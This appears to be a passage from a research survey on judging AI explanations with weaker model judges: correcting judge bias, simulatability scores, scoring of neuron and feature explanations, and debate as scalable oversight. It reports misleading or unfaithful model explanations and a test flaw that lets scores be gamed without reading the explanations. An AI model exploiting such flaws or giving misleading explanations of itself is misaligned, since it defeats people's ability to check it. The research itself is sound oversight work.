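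The best combination in the table uses *prediction-powered inference*. Its basic form takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones. If the judge passes 79% of the unlabelled answers, and on the labelled ones passes 19 points more than it should, the estimate is 60%. A refined version gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = share correct by the labels + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

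Setting λ = 1 gives the basic form, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels, so a useless judge gets a weight near 0 and does little harm. In Fiedler's biology test, this method got the sign right but estimated the difference at about +14 points, when the true difference was +4.8. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which methods of this kind have a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

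### The limit of half the labels

The combination improved on labels alone by only 0.5 points for the second explainer. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no better than the model it evaluates cannot greatly reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed. In their set-up, n answers have both a ground-truth label and a judge's verdict, and N more have only the verdict. Each label and verdict is 1 or 0. They ask how many labels the verdicts can replace if the estimate must be *unbiased*, meaning right on average over repeated samples.

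The number of labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between labels and verdicts. Even with unlimited verdicts, the variance of the best estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the labels alone. An evaluator therefore needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many labels for the same precision. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best λ. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. In the invented example, ρ² is 0.39 for the first explainer and 0.15 for the second, so the judge saves at most 39% of the labels for the first and 15% for the second.

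Their main theorem concerns the judge's *agreement*, the share of its verdicts that match the labels. On yes-or-no questions, agreement is the judge's accuracy. If agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

The proof fixes the agreement and the model's accuracy, which leaves only the split of the judge's mistakes between false acceptances and false rejections. The correlation turns out to be highest at one of the two extremes:

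- **The judge accepts no wrong answers.** Suppose the model is right on 90 of 100 answers and the judge's verdicts match 90 of the labels. The judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, and its 10 mistakes must then be rejections of correct ones. Half of its rejections are mistaken, and ρ² is 0.44. As both figures approach 100%, ρ² approaches 0.5, but half of the rejections are still mistaken.
- **The judge accepts every wrong answer.** Its only rejections are then of correct answers, and ρ² is at most 1/9.

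A weak judge of a strong explainer is probably closer to the second case. Suppose it rejects only 17% of wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Qwen3-32B's mathematics, and accepts 95% of correct ones. If 90% of the answers are correct, using the judge saves about 2% of the labels. The saving is about 1% in the earlier example, where the judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the model gets those 80 and 5 more right.

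In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, real judges mostly stayed below the limit even when the theorem did not apply. On MMLU, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B judged other models by using their own answers as the key. Except when judging the far weaker Llama 2 7B, they never saved more than half the labels and often saved much less. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged six models and experts supplied the labels, the possible saving came close to half for some models but never reached it. These models are now old, but the theorem holds for any judge and any model that meet its conditions.

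### Why agreement says little about bias

Evaluators often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with agreement r can give a score that is off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. If a model is right 70% of the time and the judge's agreement is 85%, the judge could pass 85% of the answers if all its mistakes are false acceptances, or 55% if all are false rejections. The mix of these mistakes can differ from model to model, so 85% agreement guarantees a correct ranking only for models more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points.

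High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save labels either. The judge described earlier, which accepts a random 90% of answers when 90% are correct, agrees with the labels 82% of the time, but it saves no labels because its ρ is 0.

Low agreement can also be harmless if the judge's mistakes are random. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong one at random. It ranked ten leading models almost perfectly, whereas Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, had ranked them poorly. Random mistakes lower every model's score in a similar way, but a real judge's mistakes favour models that make the same ones.

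### Ways around the limit

The factor of two depends on several assumptions, including that the judge is no more reliable than the model and that its verdicts are yes or no. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving becomes a factor of 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could cut the labels needed to a quarter. This could happen where checking is much easier than solving. Letting Llama 3.1 405B report probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts improved the savings on MMLU, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for that case, and the saving stayed below half when the judged model was the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

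The theorem also assumes that the evaluator picks the answers to label uniformly at random. Dividing the questions by subject changes little, since the saving was still below half in each of MMLU's 57 subjects when GPT-4 judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later paper, *Metric Match* (2026), selects a representative subset for people to label. This cut the number of labels needed to estimate a judge's reliability by 32.5% on average compared with random selection.

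*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also adapts the choice of items, but keeps it partly random. The randomness makes the intervals valid however bad the judges are, and better judges only reduce the number of labels needed. The intervals remained valid in a test where every judge's signal pointed the wrong way on the same 8% of items, as might happen if the judges shared a blind spot.

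Another option is to use estimates that may be slightly biased, which Dorner and colleagues' limit does not cover. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses maximum likelihood with constraints on the judges. But any such constraint has to hold for the explainer under evaluation. A bound on the false acceptance rate that comes from weaker explainers could fail in the same way as the shared correction.

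### Reporting a judge's score

A confidence interval based only on the number of answers judged can be very narrow and still miss the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.70 that graded 1,000 answers. Intervals around its raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except when that accuracy was near the few values where the bias is small. Their own interval also accounts for uncertainty in TPR and TNR, which they estimated from 200 labelled answers, and it contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Such intervals can be wide, and on Chatbot Arena they spanned 18 to 27 percentage points.

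Fiedler adds a checklist for reports. They should state whether the score is raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used and which model's answers were labelled. They should also give TPR, TNR and J with intervals, plus the difference in J when comparing two models. Models with a clear difference in J should not share a correction, but a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included 0, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large as judge put Gemma 9 points behind Qwen when the two were practically tied.

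## Explanations scored by how well they help another model predict

Correcting a judge's score requires ground-truth labels, which usually come from someone who knows the right answers. In a prediction test, the labels come from the explainer. The predictor model forecasts how the explainer will answer a related question, and the researchers then ask the explainer that question. The explainer's answer is the ground truth even if it is wrong, because the test scores only the explanation.

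The method comes from research on explainable AI. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA defined *simulatability* as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation. Early tests relied on human users and were hard to scale. Models can now do the predicting, so researchers must decide how capable the predictor should be.

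### How the score works

Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, follow these steps:

1. The explainer reads a description of, say, an employee, predicts whether that person will soon leave the company, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a related case from the same dataset, one that differs in at most two features.
3. The predictor sees both descriptions and the explainer's first answer, and predicts the second answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
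4. The explainer answers the second question, and the researchers check both predictions.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a mix of low salary, entry-level position, age and education. In a related case, the employee had been there longer and had more education. A reader of the two explanations would expect GPT-5.2 to change its answer and Claude to keep the same one, and both did. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had that model's own explanation, and were wrong when they had the other model's.

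The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right on 70 of 100 related questions without explanations and on 79 with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations cut the number of errors by 30%. The gain would be the same whether they fixed 9 predictions and spoiled none or fixed 20 and spoiled 11. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no change in accuracy, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

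Dividing by the room for improvement accounts for predictors starting at different accuracies. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 is only 3 points, but it removes 30% of the errors, so the gain is 0.30.

The related questions have to be close to the original one. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which a model reasons that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to guess what weight the model would give for the bill, and no explanation of the first answer could provide that. When Mayne and colleagues allowed larger differences between the two questions, the gain from Qwen3-32B's explanations fell.

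### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 explainers from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets about health, business and ethics, and every question had two possible answers.

Every model's explanations improved predictions on average. The normalized gain ranged from 0.11 for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B. Beyond a modest size, larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.28. Some of the missing gain was unattainable because explainers do not always give the same answer to the same question. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have produced a gain of 0.78, compared with the measured 0.36.

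These averages include some failures. On the dataset of moral dilemmas, the average gain was only 0.06, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −0.30, meaning predictors did worse with them than without them. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, contradicting that principle.

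Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 6% to 15% of cases among the ten models for which they list figures, with the highest rates for the smallest models. These rates include cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so they do not measure how often an explanation caused the error.

The study's conclusions did not depend on any one of the five predictors. The predictors ranked the 18 explainers similarly, with a Kendall's W of 0.75 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). Ensembles of four predictors agreed more closely, at 0.95, but high agreement is expected because any two of these ensembles share three predictors.

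The size of the gain depended on the predictor. The last column of this table comes from putting the published accuracies into the formula.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 0.24 |
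| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 0.23 |

The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points and the others 11 or 12. Normalizing only narrows this difference. Part of the gap may exist because the two groups were given different numbers of questions. The explainers' inconsistency may also contribute, because it keeps predictors from reaching the 100% that the formula assumes is possible. This assumption lowers a predictor's score more the closer the predictor is to the real limit.

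### What the gain consists of

A predictor can become more accurate without learning what drives the explainer. Without explanations, predictors predicted too often that the explainer would change its answer. Qwen3-32B predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the explainer kept its answer, and explanations cut this to 20.4%. Mayne and colleagues interpret this drop as explanations correcting a bias.

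An explanation supports the explainer's first answer, so it may also simply make the predictor more likely to expect the same answer again. This would resemble the shift that makes judges lenient. The published rates imply that explanations made Qwen3-32B better at spotting real changes only if the explainers changed their answers on more than about 35% of the related questions. For Gemini 3 Flash, the threshold is about 11%.

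Mayne and colleagues ran a better test by replacing each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. If any argument for that answer helped the predicting model equally, the swap should not change how well it predicts.

| Explained models | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
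| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in all five families, even when the outside explainer was the stronger model. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is statistically clear but small, since outside explanations, written without access to the explained model's workings, provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the score therefore reflects information that another capable model could provide about the case, such as which features of an employee's record usually matter.

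Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar split with questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning by Llama 3 8B raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 percentage points when it predicted Llama's other answers, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted other models' answers.

Their study also shows an advantage of prediction over rating, since fluent writing by itself did little to raise accuracy. For Llama, a fixed template that quoted the passage's most influential sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points, while GPT-4o mini's smoother prose version of the highest-ranked evidence raised it by only 1.7 points. A judge that rates explanations might well have rated the smoother version higher.

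### The same explanations, weak and strong predictors

None of the five predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study was among the strongest models available. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used predictors ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8 on a much less orderly task.

The researchers had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, when describing a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers used such experiments to write claims for predictors to assess. Each claim stated that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate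 by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims were plausible because they described edits the agent had chosen to try.

Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B each explained their own behaviour. Five predictors then assessed the claims, once from the conversation alone and once with the explanation added. The models' ordinary explanations did not help the predictors. Karvonen and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the agent's reports of what had caused such behaviour. The new explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate.

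Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong. The fine-tuned models learned their style from training reports that listed edits with their measured effects, but they ran no experiments at test time. Strong predictors could already judge many claims from the conversation, so they had more correct predictions to lose. The researchers add that the test may be unfair to good explanations, because the conversations were long, an explanation often did not address the particular edit in the claim, and a weak predictor might fail to apply a largely correct explanation.

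Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. An employee record lists a handful of features, any of which could matter, and the explainer makes an ordinary yes-or-no decision about it. In Karvonen and colleagues' data, a model has done something unusual in response to an open-ended prompt, and the cause could be a single phrase. The studies' findings on self-knowledge also differ. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict its own reactions to edits, it did no better than Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same data about Qwen, and the reverse experiment gave the same result.

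The difference between the tasks may be why ordinary explanations helped in one study and not in the other. But all five predictors had the same task, so it can't be why the same explanations affected weak and strong predictors in opposite ways.

### Whether the score belongs to the explanation

One set of explanations can have both effects. Suppose, for example, that the explanations point to the right prediction 65% of the time and every predictor follows them.

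| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with explanations | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak predictor | 55% | 65% | 0.22 |
| Strong predictor | 80% | 65% | −0.75 |

The explanations are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the readers. An ideal reader would never lose accuracy on average, because it would weight the explanations by their reliability and ignore them when its own predictions were better. A negative gain therefore requires both misleading explanations and a reader that relies on them too much. A gain of zero could mean that the explanation is uninformative, that the reader can't use it, or that the reader already had the information in it.

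Explanations also help more on some kinds of test question than on others, and which kinds depends on the reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an earlier study by Hong and Roth, the weaker reader often gained most on questions that replaced a key term with a related one. For the stronger reader, questions that changed a quantifier, for example from "all birds" to "some birds", were among those with the largest and most stable gains. The stronger reader had little to gain on questions that added background facts, because it was already right 62.7% of the time without explanations, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one.

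So the score describes an explanation, a reader and a set of questions together. This is fine if the aim is to find out whether explanations will help a particular overseer. The predictor should then resemble the overseer, weaknesses included, and the 0.22 in the table is a real benefit. But the same number would be misleading as a measure of faithfulness, since those explanations are wrong about a third of the time.

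A strong predictor provides a harder test of faithfulness. Even without the explanation, it can produce most of what any capable model could say about the case, so if the explanation still improves its accuracy, the explanation is more likely to contain something specific to the explainer. A strong predictor can also bypass the explanation and answer the question independently, a risk noted in the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The gain reveals this because it compares accuracy with and without the explanation, whereas accuracy with the explanation would not reveal it on its own. The choice of predictor also matters for training, because developers can train explainers to raise this score, as Hase and Potts (2026) do in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

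### Explanations of neurons and features

Researchers also score explanations of a model's internal parts this way. A *neuron* is a unit inside the model that has a value, its *activation*, at every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. An explanation of a neuron might be that it activates on words for returning or going back. The explainer describes a part of another model instead of its own answer, and the recorded activations are the ground truth.

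Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 received texts and a neuron's activations on them, and wrote a short explanation. A predictor, also GPT-4, then used only the explanation to estimate the neuron's activation at each token of new text. The score was the correlation between estimated and real activations. In an announcement with the same title, OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. It reported that explanations from more capable models scored higher, but that even GPT-4's were worse than human-written ones.

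A high score did not guarantee an accurate explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined the top 0.6% of these neurons, whose explanations GPT-4 itself had rated as good. When an explanation implied that a neuron should activate, it did so 64% of the time, and the explanations covered only half of the activations. Predicting when a neuron is active also does not establish what it does. When Huang and colleagues intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their explanations suggested.

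Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so later work mostly explains *features* instead. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands or millions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ways to score feature explanations with less compute. The table compares two of them with the original score.

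| Score | What the predictor sees besides the explanation | What it has to say |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A text | How strongly the feature activates at each token |
| Detection | Whole passages | Which passages activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Passages with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature |

Simulation scores are correlations, so chance level is 0. Detection and fuzzing scores measure how well the predictor separates two kinds of passage, and their chance level is 0.5.

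The three scores can disagree about the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one feature as active on web links with query parameters, and this explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the predictor only had to recognize whether the marked text was in a link, while in simulation it had to predict which part of the link activated the feature. Another explanation, which described a feature as active on verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal writing, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It described the type of word clearly but the contexts too vaguely.

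A weaker predictor gives lower scores to the same explanations. These are Paulo and colleagues' median scores:

| Predictor | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The smallest model gives the lowest score in each column. Replacing Llama 70B with Claude makes a difference only in simulation, the most demanding task, and Claude's detection score is slightly below Llama 70B's. Each task therefore seems to require a certain level of ability from the predictor, beyond which more ability adds little.

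A weak predictor lowers scores as much as a weak explainer does. When Llama 8B replaced Llama 70B as the explainer, median scores fell from 0.76 to 0.70 on fuzzing, from 0.74 to 0.70 on detection and from 0.29 to 0.26 on simulation. They fell by the same amounts in the table above, where the explanations stayed the same and Llama 8B did the predicting. A reader therefore can't tell from a fuzzing score of 0.70 alone which of the two models was weak.

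### Choices that change the scores

Such a score depends on many choices besides the predictor. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, keeping the predictor fixed and changing four other choices: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of the explanations.

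Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score varies when the researchers change something that should not matter. An ICC near 1 means features keep their scores, and an ICC near 0 means a feature's score under one condition barely predicts its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

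| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Rewording an explanation barely changes its simulation and detection scores, as it should if they depend on what the explanation means, but drawing different examples from the same texts changes these scores almost completely. Fuzzing scores were unreliable under every change, including rewording, although in Paulo and colleagues' study they had matched human ratings of explanations best, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

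Some instability across text collections may be legitimate, because a good explanation of a feature that responds to computer code can still score poorly on Wikipedia articles. But van der Ben and colleagues found low reliability even between two collections of general web text, and differences between collections can't explain instability across random draws.

Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But for simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The average over many explanations can therefore be fairly stable even when the score of any one of them is close to random, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to certify a single explanation.

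Researchers mostly use these scores to compare types of sparse autoencoder. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the four choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. These shares are approximate because the experiments did not cover every combination of choices. The shares also leave out the effect of changing the predictor.

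### High scores without reading the explanation

A predictor might also succeed by using clues in the test that are unrelated to the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) looked for such clues in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website with explanations of features.

A typical test of a GPT-2 small feature has 20 passages that activate the feature and 5 that do not. In the activating passages, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In each non-activating passage, it marks random tokens. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation in the activating passages. More tokens have some activation than reach the 30% threshold, so the non-activating passages get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in the activating ones.

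Someone can therefore pass the test by counting marks. Chen's rule accepts a passage unless it has the number of marks that the software gives to wrong passages. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, while the language models that took the test with the explanations scored 0.838. The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplied that number. A version without it still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, where the models scored 0.844. On a small set of tests for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, that version had no clear advantage.

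Simulation tests contain other clues. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 passages so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. Predicting activation only on that token, without using any explanation, gives a correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

The language models may not have used these clues. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that right and wrong passages had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule fell to chance, at 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, random explanations scored 0.51 on fuzzing, about what guessing would give, which also suggests that the models didn't rely on the clues. Llama was probably using the explanations in the original tests too, but its score there could not have established this, because a rule that ignored the explanations scored higher.

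Chen proposes a condition that a score should meet before it counts as evidence about an explanation:

score with the real explanation > best score of any rule that ignores explanations ≥ score with a shuffled explanation

A shuffled explanation is one that belongs to a different feature. The first inequality guards against clues in the test, and the second checks that the predictor's success depends on having the right explanation. The "best" rule is only the best one anyone has tried, so passing doesn't rule out other clues in the test.

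Chen did not find that the clues had put features in the wrong order, but the evidence is weak. When he planted a clue in half of the features, his test for wrong orderings missed it in all 200 attempts.

Chen ran a better simulation test with two predictors, cutting new passages at random positions so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text, reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 and 0.019. Both predictors were clearly using the explanations, but Llama's score was only 59% of Jev's with the same explanations.

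## Whether a critic or opponent makes up for a weak judge

Prediction tests measure how well an explanation conveys a model's behaviour, but not whether the model's answer is right. Someone still has to judge the answer, and a weak judge may need help. Another capable model could look for mistakes. For example, if the judge has accepted an explanation of why 221 is prime, the other model could point out that 13 × 17 = 221.

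### The argument for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a game. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. In an example about where to go on vacation, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, but if both agents always choose their strongest reply, its outcome is evidence about the arguments they left out.

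Trusting the result requires four premises:

- The argument for a wrong answer contains a flaw.
- The opponent can find the flaw.
- The judge can recognise the flaw once the opponent points to it.
- Lying is harder than refuting a lie, so an agent that wants to win does best by telling the truth.

Irving and colleagues call the last of these their central claim and say that only experiments can show where it holds.

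Under ideal conditions, debate lets a judge settle questions far beyond its own abilities. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 221. There are 47, but an explainer that mistakes 221 for a prime will claim 48. The opponent asks it to split the total, and it claims 29 primes up to 110 and 19 from 111 to 221. The 29 is right, so the opponent challenges the 19. The explainer has to split that figure too, and after at most eight splits the two disagree about a single number, 221. The judge only has to add up the figures and check whether that number is prime. For a range up to a billion, 30 splits would be enough.

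More generally, let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on a claim q after an argument x and a reply y, with 1 for acceptance. The explainer can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further statement in a debate adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that, with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge with limited computing time can settle every problem in PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge that only checks one model's solutions can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

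Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw an image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge, a simple image classifier, could identify 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels, it picked the right digit 88.9% of the time. The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this, because the programs could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one had no way to show that a stroke of the 8 was missing.

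Debate relies on an opponent pointing out a specific flaw, but some wrong answers don't have one. The case for a wrong answer can combine many pieces of weak evidence, none of them false. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence. Unfaithful explanations are a harder problem because they can be free of errors, which leaves an opponent that reads only the text with nothing to point to. Debate can therefore help a weak judge more with assessing correctness than with assessing faithfulness.

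### Judges that could not see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on two-answer questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. The capability gap was that the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. In some trials, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In others, one copy acted as a consultant and argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. A tool marked the quotations that came from the story. The researchers scored the judge's choice of answer, not the arguments.

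| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate made up for most of what the judge was missing.

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters, and each one persuaded the judge more often when it argued for the right answer. This advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. As a result, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This supports the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the quotation tool probably contributed to the advantage, because it let the judge ignore invented passages.

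Earlier experiments on the same set of questions had mixed results. Two studies from 2022 found that short debates between people did not help human judges, but Julian Michael and colleagues found a benefit in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues attributed the difference to their longer debates, the judges' freedom to ask questions, and the judges' inability to read the story at all. In their study, debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

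### Judges that could see everything

Debaters who quote from a story can obviously help a judge that isn't shown it. Kenton and colleagues asked whether debate also helps a judge that lacks ability rather than information. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and hid an article from the judge in only three of them. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Again the researchers scored the judge's choice between two answers.

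Debate beat consultancy in every type of task. The table compares debate with the same judge answering alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

When nothing is hidden from the judge, it may be able to answer correctly without help, and a debate exposes it to a skilful argument for the wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had little to gain from their arguments. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from the debates. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates.

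Debaters again did better when they argued for the right answer. But on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, and better debaters barely improved the judge's accuracy. The more encouraging trend that Khan and colleagues found may depend on hiding the text from the judge.

### A consultant that is wrong half the time

Debate's consistent lead over consultancy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. When Gemini 1.5 Pro chose its own answers to the text questions with nothing hidden, 84% of them were correct. In this invented example, the judge is more trusting in consultancy than in debate:

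| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the explainer argues for the right answer 50% of the time | 65% | 75% |
| Accuracy if the explainer argues for the right answer 84% of the time | 82% | 78% |

Debate wins by 10 points when the explainer is wrong half the time, but loses by 4 when the explainer is wrong as often as a real model would be. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases.

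Kenton and colleagues saw a similar reversal on the tasks with a hidden article. When they counted only the cases in which the explainer argued for its own answer, judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate. But debate still made judges much better at rejecting the explainer's wrong answers. If the verdicts serve as training rewards, that improvement can justify some loss of accuracy.

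### Critics on programming problems and grid puzzles

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate in which neither debater has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The explainer argues for its own solution, a critic that is another copy of the same model says whether it agrees, and the weaker judge decides. They compared this with consultancy, in which the explainer defends the same kind of answer without a critic. The judge sees the whole problem in both cases.

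The researchers scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer. The table lists the gain from debate over consultancy in points and the share of problems each model solved alone, which measures the capability gap.

| Explainer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (explainer, judge) | Gain |
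|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
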